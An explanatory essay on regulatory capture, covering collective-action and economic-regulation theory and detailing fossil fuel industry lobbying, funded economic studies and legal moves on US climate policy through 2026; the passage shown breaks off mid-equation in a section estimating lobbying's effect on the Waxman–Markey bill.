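# Concentrated industry interests and regulatory capture in fossil fuels and frontier AI

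## What is regulatory capture, and why might a few firms beat a large public?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea largely by studying American railways, airlines and trucking firms. Critics now apply it to oil companies and to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Policies that harm the many more than they benefit the few are common, and some last for decades. It is an old puzzle why such policies survive in a democracy, where everyone has a vote.

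The American sugar quota, which keeps the price of sugar up by limiting imports, is a standard example. Cowen and Tabarrok point out in an economics textbook that a handful of producers collect the gains, while the costs fall on millions of consumers, none of whom loses enough to make a fight worthwhile. The producers have a concentrated interest, meaning that few parties hold it and each has much to gain or lose. The consumers' interest is diffuse, or spread over so many people that each has little reason to act on it. They also have little reason to find out that the quota exists, which economists call rational ignorance.

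### Who will pay for a shared benefit

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because a public that knew exactly what the quota cost would probably still do very little. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A tariff or a lower tax benefits every member of the group that wanted it, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member does best when the others pay. Enjoying a benefit that others paid to obtain for the whole group is called free-riding. In a large group everyone can reason this way, and then nobody pays, even if they all agree about the goal and how to reach it. Olson therefore thought it was a logical mistake to assume, as many social scientists of the time did, that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it much as an individual pursues a private interest.

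Olson also worked out when a member would pay regardless. Call the value of the benefit to the whole group V, the cost of getting it C, and one member's fraction of the gain F. That member stands to gain F × V. Footing the entire bill alone is worthwhile whenever F × V is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by V, whenever

F > C/V.

An invented example shows how much F matters. Suppose two sides dispute a rule, and a $100 million campaign has an expected value of $1 billion to whichever side wins. C/V is then 0.1. One side has five firms of equal size, so F is 0.2. Each firm's share of the gain is $200 million, and any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $100 million ahead. The other side has 100 million people with $10 each at stake, so none of them would pay for the campaign alone. Splitting the cost does not help much. Each person's equal share would be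 only one dollar, but that dollar is a hundred-millionth of the campaign's budget. If the odds of winning rise in proportion to the money spent, it returns a ten-millionth of a dollar to its giver on average.

The two sides in this example have the same total at stake. If the public's loss were instead $5 billion, five times the firms' gain, each person would have $50 at stake rather than $10, and still nobody would pay. A policy can therefore survive even when it does more harm than good in total.

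When F > C/V, a group will presumably act, but it may not. Each of the five firms would rather one of the others paid, so they might all hold out for a while, though Olson doubted that they would keep making that mistake forever. If no member would profit from paying alone, even a group of two may fail to act. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give an example in which two poor citizens could lobby against a wealthy one with more at stake. Success is worth B to each poor citizen, and lobbying costs each of them c. A poor citizen who lobbies alone has an expected benefit of B/2, and if both lobby, each has an expected benefit of 2B/3. When c is between those amounts, both would be better off if both lobbied, but neither does, because each weighs only their own cost and benefit.

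Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has reason to pay the full cost of what the group wants, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Groups in between are small enough for members to watch one another, and may or may not reach a deal. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, a few members are less likely to profit from paying for everyone, and the group must spend more on finding and bargaining with its members before it achieves anything.

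Even small groups tend to spend less than would be best for them jointly. If another $50 million of campaigning would bring the five firms a further $200 million, they should collectively spend it, but each firm's share would be only $40 million, so none would pay for it alone. Small groups also tend to share the cost unfairly. Suppose one firm would get 64 per cent of the original $1 billion and four smaller firms 9 per cent each. The large firm gains $640 million, so it will pay the $100 million. The small firms would gain only $90 million each, so they would not pay alone, and they don't need to because the large firm will. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he apologised for the word's moral overtones, and suggested that it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO.

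Firms in an industry usually fund joint action through a trade association. Olson reported that 153 of 421 associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members, and that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly 50 per cent of the cost. Associations also keep members by offering benefits that non-members cannot get, such as trade statistics, credit references on customers, help with collecting bills and technical advice. Olson called these selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contribute. They matter even more to large groups, which in his view can hardly organise without them. American doctors joined the American Medical Association in part for its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

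Business does not always win. Olson thought that particular industries had disproportionate power over matters specific to them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, but business as a whole is another large, latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for it, drew about half its money from about 5 per cent of its members, and failed to stop the growth of welfare legislation and progressive taxation. It faced opposition from organised labour and other large groups on broad questions, whereas an industry is often the only organised group involved in a narrow one.

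Writers often credit Olson with the formula "concentrated benefits, dispersed costs", but Michael Giberson (2010) points out that Olson's book is mostly about how a group gets prospective members to bear private costs for a shared gain. Olson explained who asks governments for favours, but not why governments grant them.

### Regulation as something an industry obtains

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit". The prevailing view had been that governments regulate to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are lapses. The state can compel people, which no firm can do, so an industry that can borrow this power has a more effective tool than clever pricing.

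Stigler's opening example was oil import quotas, which were then costing Americans $5 billion or more a year in dearer petroleum products. He asked why the industry had not sought $2.5 billion in cash instead, which would have pleased it just as much. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, but Stigler thought oilmen themselves would laugh at that. A tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. His own explanation was that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining, whereas the quotas kept the gain among those refiners.

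Stigler hypothesized from this that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk carrier since Congress created the board in 1938. Industries also seek subsidies, legal price-fixing and burdens on substitutes for their products. When trucks began to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, where it competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

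Stigler argues that voters do not stop this because elections give them little control over any single policy. A shopper can buy a preferred product that day, but a voter only occasionally gets to choose, and then between bundles of policies, most of which hardly affect them. Voters therefore have little reason to study any one policy. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to back an opponent, and cannot build a majority from people who are each mildly annoyed by a different subsidy. Parties need votes and resources, and industries can supply both. In the United States today, industries use those resources partly for lobbying, which is paid, direct contact with officials or lawmakers to influence a decision. Federal law requires firms to disclose much of it. Industries also fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums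 on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Stigler saw limits to what industries can get from politics. Outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs, and small firms have more influence than they do in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. This extends Olson's argument, since small firms escape part of the group's costs and also receive a larger share of the benefits relative to their size.

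The evidence was thin for such a large claim. Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not easily take, and where the roads were better. That fits a contest of interests, although good roads are also a public-spirited reason to allow heavy trucks. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers, gave weaker support. More than half of the statistical relationships he tested were not significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

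### When the industry loses

*George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, is a set of reassessments in which several contributors argued that Stigler had gone much too far. "Stigler overclaims," wrote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. Cass Sunstein, who had overseen federal rule-making in the Obama White House, called the central claim false. One of his counterexamples was a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers fought it hard, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter noted that the established drug companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 opposed both. He also noted that large firms spent heavily against environmental rules that they could bear more easily than their smaller rivals could.

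Stigler had allowed for burdensome rules but treated them as exceptions. But health, safety and environmental regulation grew enormously in the years around his article, and it is hard to describe most of it as something industry obtained for itself. Sunstein's list does not settle the matter either, because he chose the examples and had been one of the regulators. An industry may also fight a law, lose, and then shape how officials apply it. Sam Peltzman, an economist who had extended Stigler's theory, took roughly this position in the same volume, writing that industries mostly resist new regulation but play a prominent part in how it works once it exists.

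A better theory would explain when each side is likely to win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson tried to provide one by considering costs and benefits separately. A policy may concentrate its costs on a few or spread them over many, and the same is true of its benefits, which gives four combinations. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reports Wilson's names for them, and *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the politics he expected from each.

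| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight in public and keep renegotiating, as unions and employers do over unfair labour practices | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody rouses the public against an evil and overcomes an organised industry, as with American car safety laws in the 1960s |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: a small group gains at everyone's expense and prefers not to attract notice, as with a subsidy to one product | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most people benefit, as with social security paid for from general taxes |

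Stigler's theory describes client politics well but entrepreneurial politics badly. In entrepreneurial politics, the costs fall on an industry with strong reasons to organise, and the benefits go to a public that has little reason to. Laws of this kind pass when a legislator or campaigner stands to gain by taking up the cause, often after a scandal or disaster. Wilson expected sponsors to focus on a particular corporation or victim to personify the problem, and to avoid compromise because a heavily compromised bill loses the moral appeal that won it support. A safety rule for a dangerous product would normally fit this category, as would a rule that made a few AI developers pay to reduce a risk to everyone.

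The public can also win by less dramatic means. In 1986 the United States cut its top income tax rates and abolished many special deductions. Rabushka (1988), in *The Tax Reform Act Of 1986*, credits the reform to a coalition of liberals who disliked tax breaks for the rich and conservatives who wanted lower rates. The lower rates also weakened the case for keeping the deductions, since a deduction saves less tax when the rate is lower.

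Peltzman's memories of trucking deregulation, in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues, show how quickly an industry can lose its hold on policy. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to open freight transport to competition. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which would have gained, hardly lobbied. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, explained that most members had truckers in their districts, and the plan failed. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was high, and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. He wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years Congress had enacted everything in the 1971 plan. The truckers were as concentrated as before, but politicians now found the old arrangement harder to defend.

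Wilson's table has two practical weaknesses. First, nobody may know in advance who will bear a policy's costs or enjoy its benefits, an objection DeLong takes from the legal scholar Peter Schuck. This is normal with a new technology. Second, Gustavsson argues that the classification depends on the starting point. Repealing a safety rule counts as a benefit to a few firms if the baseline is the existing rule, but only as the removal of a burden if the baseline is a world without the rule. People who want the repeal will choose the second baseline. Wilson distinguished adopting a new policy from amending it later, because controversy over government's right to act at all tends to fade once a law is in place. The quieter bargaining that follows may suit organised firms better, a possibility that later research on public attention has taken up.

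### What has to be shown

Industries win some contests and lose others, so "capture" should not describe every rule a firm likes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the term for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Their definition covers both how legislators write laws and how officials apply them.

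Regulatory capture also covers two different aims. In entry-barrier capture, which Stigler studied, established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, delayed, left unenforced or never made. One route to corrosive capture is federal preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think corrosive capture is probably now much more common than entry-barrier capture, because so many modern rules concern health, safety and the environment and apply across industries. A rule that binds every firm in the economy is little use against a particular competitor, and most firms would just like it to be cheaper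 to follow.

The two aims can be hard to tell apart from outside. In 2009 American carmakers joined President Obama in endorsing tighter fuel-economy standards. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues that a single national standard protected them from a patchwork of state rules and from foreign competitors. If that is right, the rule the firms wanted was stricter than one alternative and weaker than another.

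Capture is also a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the public is still better off with the captured regulation than with none, and strong if it is not. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60 to run and obey. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 30, the public still gains 10, and repeal would be a mistake. If it reduces them by 50, the public loses 10, and the rule needs to be replaced or repealed. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture and that strong capture is rare.

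To show that capture has occurred, Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence on each part of the definition. The accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry acted deliberately and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is therefore not enough. Stigler had recommended deducing a law's intended effects from its actual effects, but almost any rule benefits somebody, so an accuser can nearly always find a beneficiary and claim that it arranged the rule.

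In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney thought the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads" and would come round to their point of view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one interested lawyer expected the railways to capture the commission, though writers have long quoted it as proof that they did.

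Another well-known case may not have been capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations. Scholars attributed this to the incumbents' influence. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure, as Moss and Carpenter relate. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and reception clear, so the incumbents benefited without needing to capture the commission.

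Officials can even favour large firms consistently without being under their influence. As Carpenter explains in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues, a careful regulator of new products has more data on companies that have submitted many before, so it has reason to trust them sooner than a newcomer. The newcomer sees bias even though the regulator is responding sensibly to what it knows, and the pattern of decisions looks much the same as it would if the regulator were captured.

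The same caution applies to money. The fossil fuel industry's spending on climate policy is evidence that companies tried to influence governments, but showing that they succeeded would take further evidence. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a demanding standard will miss some real capture, since firms seldom leave a record of efforts to shape a rule against the public interest. They accept this risk because they think false diagnoses are currently the more common error. They also think false diagnoses do harm, because people who see capture everywhere tend to conclude that the only cure is to abolish the regulation, which is what the industry wanted in a case of corrosive capture.

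## What did the fossil fuel industry do to shape climate policy?

A limit on carbon emissions is a clear case of Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, because companies that produce or burn coal, oil and gas bear the costs while nearly everyone benefits, including people not yet born. From 1989, those companies lobbied officials, advertised, paid for economic research and cast doubt on climate science, mostly to prevent binding limits. They did not always agree. By 2026, some oil producers wanted the US government to give up its main legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, while the industry's largest trade association wanted the government to keep part of it.

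### Lobbying Congress

In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle used federal disclosure reports to estimate how much organisations spent lobbying on climate change between 2000 and 2016. He searched nearly two million records for 12 terms, including "climate change", "carbon", "Kyoto", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 matching reports. He then allocated spending in proportion, so if a tenth of the utilities' reports in a given year matched, he counted a tenth of their lobbying budget as climate lobbying. This assumes that matching reports covered about as much spending as other reports, so his totals are estimates rather than disclosed sums.

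By one measure, climate lobbying came to more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent the most, at $554 million. Fossil fuel companies spent $370 million and transport companies $252 million.

Annual spending on climate lobbying stayed below $50 million through 2006, then climbed to a peak of $362 million in 2009, more than 9 per cent of all federal lobbying that year. Democrats held Congress and the White House, and the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. After Republicans won the House in 2010, spending fell from $716 million in 2009–10 to $229 million in 2013–14, even though members introduced almost as many climate bills (234, compared with 248). Brulle thinks spending fell because the later bills had no real chance under a divided government.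 In Olson's terms, a campaign against a bill is worth little if the bill is going to fail anyway.

Fossil fuel, utility and transport companies, together with general business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies on lobbying by about 10 to 1. Some of the larger group's money supported climate bills. Brulle's data do not include which side each lobbyist took, so the ratio does not compare spending against climate laws with spending for them. Brulle cites Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, who found that utilities with a lot of gas-fired generation lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010 because they expected to gain from it, while utilities that relied on coal lobbied against it. A few companies joined one coalition that supported such legislation and another that opposed it. Grumbach, whom Brulle also cites, thinks these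 companies were hedging because they preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it was coming.

The figures are too low as a measure of total political effort because they leave out advertising, public relations and money for think tanks. By one estimate, American organisations spend about as much on this kind of indirect work as on lobbying itself. Brulle did not try to measure whether the lobbying changed any outcome.

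### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon left more evidence of what it knew than most firms do. In 2015, journalists found internal memos showing that its scientists had warned executives about global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of those warnings against the warming that followed.

The researchers collected 16 temperature projections from 12 documents that company scientists wrote between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had made 12 of the projections with their own models, mostly alongside academics, and had taken the other four from outside research. A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observed warming by no more than statistical uncertainty could explain. On the simplest test, which compared warming in degrees per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63 per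 cent) were accurate. Some projections came from the same graph and differed only in how much carbon dioxide they assumed. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 per cent) were accurate.

On average, Exxon's projections implied 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in academic and government models from roughly the same period. Four of the six Exxon projections that failed the simplest test predicted too little warming, so the company's scientists did not tend to exaggerate it.

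Exxon had made its own projections of global warming, but its executives told the public that such projections were unreliable. An internal memo from 1988 set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections of the future climate relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the world would be 1.3°C warmer at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450, but Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of those two concentrations would differ, because "the models simply are not that good".

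Some of the uncertainty was real, because the company's scientists did not know exactly how fast the planet would warm. Their projections had an average margin of about 21 per cent either way, slightly wider than the 16 per cent in independent work. Supran and colleagues found no document in which the company's scientists suggested that the planet would not warm.

ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public and says it never hid its science. The second point has some merit, because five of the 12 documents were published scientific papers. Supran replied in *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace UK's journalism arm, Unearthed, that he accuses the company of contributing "quietly to climate science but loudly to promoting doubt about it", not of concealment. According to Unearthed, ExxonMobil also gave at least $30 million between 1998 and 2014 to groups that denied climate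 science, such as the Heartland Institute.

Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in those companies. But their calculations use public documents and standard temperature records, so critics can check them.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The best-known joint effort began in June 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that human-caused warming was probably under way. Sixteen organisations formed the Global Climate Coalition inside the National Association of Manufacturers. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) found from the coalition's records that membership peaked at 79 in 1991. Oil and gas organisations made up about 15 per cent of members on average, while utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45 per cent. The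 American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil trade association, represented all the major oil companies in the coalition from the start.

This was cheap for the companies involved. Annual dues in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000, and the coalition recorded spending $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001. It used the money to testify to Congress, send delegations to United Nations talks, commission economic studies and hire a public relations firm. In 1997 it also joined other trade associations in a separate $13 million advertising campaign against a treaty. The campaign's theme was "It's not global and it won't work."

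The coalition regularly argued that the science was uncertain, that emission cuts would wreck the economy, and that a treaty exempting developing countries was unfair. The first argument became difficult to defend in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that human influence on the climate was discernible. According to Brulle, the coalition's own scientists told it in a memo that month that nearly all the contrarian arguments were wrong. The coalition kept using them and took part in a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter that supported this conclusion. Critics accused Santer of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. The IPCC's chairman defended him, and governments endorsed the report in July 1996. BP left the coalition that October.

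| Date | What the coalition wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A UN climate treaty without binding emission cuts | The treaty contained none, and the coalition urged the Senate to approve it |
| 1993 | A voluntary national climate plan | The Clinton administration adopted one |
| 1995 | No move towards binding targets at UN talks in Berlin | Governments agreed to negotiate binding targets |
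| July 1997 | A Senate vote against any treaty that left out developing countries | The Senate voted 95–0 for a measure to that effect |
| December 1997 | No binding treaty at Kyoto | Governments agreed on one, with cuts for developed countries only |
| 1998–2001 | No US ratification of Kyoto | Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew in March 2001 |

The coalition did better in Washington than at international talks, where other governments had momentum. It regularly claimed credit for its successes, but it depended on members' dues and so had a reason to do so. White House talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition are better evidence because they came from the administration: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Still, officials may have been flattering their visitors, and "in part" leaves unclear how much the coalition's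 input mattered.

Free-riding eventually weakened the coalition. After the Kyoto agreement, it tried to raise money for another campaign, but most members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway and, as one official put it, "the appetite just wasn't there". Shareholders and campaigners were also pressing companies to leave, and most of the large oil and car companies did. The coalition disbanded soon after the United States withdrew from Kyoto.

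### Studies of what climate policy would cost

As its scientific arguments weakened, the industry relied more on economic ones. *Weaponizing economics* (2021), by the historian Benjamin Franta, traces 26 years of work for API and other industry bodies by one group of consultants, most of them at the firm Charles River Associates. In 1991 API paid the firm for a report in which the economist David Montgomery concluded that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent would require a tax of $200 a ton and would make the US economy 1.7 per cent smaller by 2020. Two years later, when President Clinton proposed an energy tax, API hired Montgomery again, through another firm, and he forecast the loss of nearly 400,000 jobs. API and its allies then spent millions of dollars on a campaign aimed at Democratic senators in swing states, and the tax failed in the Senate.

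A study from 1997, before the Kyoto talks, illustrates the method. Montgomery and two colleagues projected that without a climate policy, emissions in the richer countries would grow by about 60 per cent by 2030. They compared this with two other paths, one that returned emissions to their 1990 level by 2010 and one that was 10 per cent stricter. They modelled the economy as a combination of labour, capital and energy, and mostly assumed that countries would cut emissions by using less energy. They then calculated how far energy prices would have to rise to make people use less, and how much this would reduce output. The implied carbon price was $200–350 a ton in 2010 and $430–580 in 2030.

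In the model, clean energy was available only at six times the price of fossil fuel, or four times in a more optimistic version, and it never became cheaper. The model also treated the economy as already running as well as it could, so any limit on emissions would appear as a loss. It assigned no value to avoiding climate change or to cleaner air, so a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60 would count as a loss of 60.

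Politicians used the results as if they answered the larger question of whether to act. Senator Chuck Hagel cited Charles River Associates in 1997 when he introduced the measure that passed 95–0, without mentioning that the oil industry had paid for the study. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called the firm "independent" when she quoted its forecast that the Waxman–Markey bill would eliminate at least 2.3 million jobs. The reports acknowledged API's funding, but the people who promoted them often did not. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he relied on a study by some of the same economists, who had moved to another firm.

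Paul Bernstein, who worked on many of these studies, told Franta that he still considers them sound as estimates of cost but regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". He thought the models were suitable for comparing two ways of making the same emission cut, since the benefits would be equal, but not for deciding whether to make the cut. He also pointed out that the work was not far from the mainstream. The eminent economists William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling had argued in a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report that adapting to a warmer world might be cheaper than cutting emissions. The case for delay already existed, and the industry could pay for studies that covered only the costs of cutting emissions and make sure that Congress heard about them.

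### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

In January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama took office, Tillerson announced that ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax, which sets a price on each tonne of emissions without limiting the total. He presented it as a better choice than cap and trade, the policy Obama favoured, which limits total emissions and lets the price vary. By 2013 cap and trade had failed, and Tillerson said that he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today".

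ExxonMobil later renewed its support for a carbon tax. In May 2021, Unearthed reporters posing as recruiters asked Keith McCoy, one of the company's senior Washington lobbyists, about that support over Zoom. He said that a carbon tax was "not going to happen" and that the company more or less knew this, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point" when politicians asked what policies the company favored. He called it an effective "advocacy tool". He also said that the company had fought "aggressively" against some climate science and had joined "shadow groups" to do so, and that none of this was illegal.

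Channel 4 News broadcast the recording in Britain on 30 June. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said the company was "deeply apologetic" and that the remarks "in no way represent the company's position", which included a firm commitment to carbon pricing, Energy Voice reported. A spokesman added that McCoy had not helped develop the company's policies. McCoy apologised to his colleagues and said he was "deeply embarrassed", according to Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*. The House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to him in July, quoting his words and inviting him to an interview.

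McCoy had a reason to boast, because he thought he was talking to people who might find him a job, and he could not speak for everyone at the company. Tillerson's retreat in 2013 is in some ways better evidence than the recording, because he made it openly and as chief executive. But a company could sincerely prefer a carbon tax to the alternatives and still be content to get neither. McCoy complained that without a large climate bill, officials would regulate the oil industry to "death by 1,000 cuts". A uniform tax on every sector might well have suited ExxonMobil better than piecemeal regulation.

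McCoy also described what ExxonMobil was lobbying for that spring. President Biden wanted to spend $2 trillion on infrastructure, including clean energy and electric vehicles, and to pay for it with higher corporate taxes. McCoy said that one international tax provision would cost ExxonMobil close to $1 billion. He wanted a bill about half the size, limited to roads and bridges, and said he spoke every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia whom he called "the kingmaker". In late June Biden endorsed a smaller bipartisan plan with most of the climate spending removed. ExxonMobil replied that it had lobbied about taxes and had said so publicly. When the reporters asked Dan Easley, the company's chief White House lobbyist under Trump, about its successes, he also put tax first, saying that the cut in the corporate tax rate was "probably worth billions to Exxon".

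### Elections and the repeal of the endangerment finding

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected, and so whom they will later lobby. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling of January 2010 let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections. Senate Democrats' Special Committee on the Climate Crisis blamed the decision for a "lost decade" of climate legislation, and argued that fossil fuel interests had learned to spend this money anonymously. The committee's account is partisan, since it describes the other party's donors. But if the committee is right about the anonymity, spending totals for any recent election, including 2024, will miss some of the money.

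On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) formal conclusion in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The EPA had relied on the finding for many of its climate rules. In August 2025, it proposed a repeal, which drew more than 570,000 comments.

Some of the industry was enthusiastic about repealing the 2009 endangerment finding. Four regional associations, including the Permian Basin Petroleum Association and the Texas Alliance of Energy Producers, filed joint comments supporting the repeal with the Mountain States Legal Foundation, a conservative law group (*Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2025). *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits* (Chemnick, Cama and Lee, 2025) reported that fossil fuel and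 car companies almost unanimously welcomed the end of Biden's vehicle standards.

Larger interests were more nervous. Jeff Holmstead, a partner at the law firm Bracewell, told E&E News in *Energy industry to EPA* that industry groups had been asking the Trump team not to reverse the finding at all. Cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over the costs of climate change, and one of the companies' best defences has been that Congress gave EPA control of greenhouse gases, leaving no room for such suits. That defence is weaker if EPA has no power over greenhouse gases. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, warned of "increased litigation" for a similar reason, according to e-mc2.gr's *How Trump's big climate finding repeal could actually hurt big oil*.

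Reuters' *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles* (2026) reported that API's president, Mike Sommers, said in January 2026 that the group backed repeal for vehicles but not for power plants and other stationary sources. Vehicle standards reduce demand for petrol, so API's members had an obvious reason to want them repealed. Sommers explained the exception for stationary sources on legal grounds, saying that EPA clearly had authority over them.

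The final rule, which EPA announced on 12 February 2026, came close to what API had asked for. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it ended the finding for vehicles and every greenhouse gas standard that depended on it, but left in place the rules for power plants and for methane from oil and gas operations. This similarity does not show that API designed the rule. EPA had already built its proposal around vehicles the previous August, and it based the final rule entirely on a new reading of the section of the Clean Air Act that covers them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*. The government no longer needed to dispute the science, as the Global Climate Coalition had done, because it argued that the law gave EPA no power to set these standards, whatever the science showed.

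Later steps may take policy further than API wanted. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* described a further repeal in September 2026 as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation. EPA has also given oil and gas companies more time to comply with the methane rules. In October, appeal judges seemed unsure that it had followed the proper procedure, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. The February repeal is also being challenged in court, and Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) counted roughly 40 states, counties and cities in one of the challenges.

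### Protection from climate lawsuits

ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor have meanwhile asked the Supreme Court for the protection from climate lawsuits that they might lose because of the repeal. Officials in Boulder, Colorado, sued both companies under state law for the costs of coping with climate change, and a lower court let the case go ahead. The companies argue that federal law preempts such claims by local governments. Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court accepts oil industry’s bid to quash climate lawsuits* that the justices agreed in February 2026 to hear the appeal. The Trump administration supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court to Hear Bid by Oil Companies to Toss* (2026).

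The Supreme Court scheduled the argument for 5 October 2026. Dozens of similar suits could depend on the result, and none had reached trial when Inside Climate News previewed the hearing in *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*. A win would help the companies a great deal, but it could complicate the repeal that part of their industry had wanted. If the justices rule that federal law bars Boulder from acting on greenhouse gases, they may later have to decide whether the Clean Air Act gives EPA any power to act on them.

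## Did fossil fuel lobbying change what governments did?

Measuring the effect of lobbying requires estimating what would have happened without it, because companies can spend millions against a bill that would have failed anyway. The most detailed estimate is for the Waxman–Markey bill, which aimed to cut US greenhouse gas emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009, and the Senate gave up on its own version on 22 July 2010. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 per cent to 42 per cent, at an expected cost to the world of $60 billion.

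### How the estimate works

American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not whether it wanted them to pass. Public statements are little help because a company may have reasons to mislead. Meng and Rode looked instead at how each company's share price moved as the bill's prospects changed.

They used betting-market prices to estimate the bill's chance of passing. Meng (2013) had already developed this method in *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, using a contract traded on the website Intrade from May 2009. Rescaled, the contract paid $1 if a US cap-and-trade system became law by the end of 2010 and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents meant that traders put the chance at roughly 40 per cent. The price responded to political news, and fell when Lindsey Graham, the only Republican senator working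 on the bill, withdrew in April 2010.

For each company, Meng estimated the equation

r = γ × Δθ + n + e.

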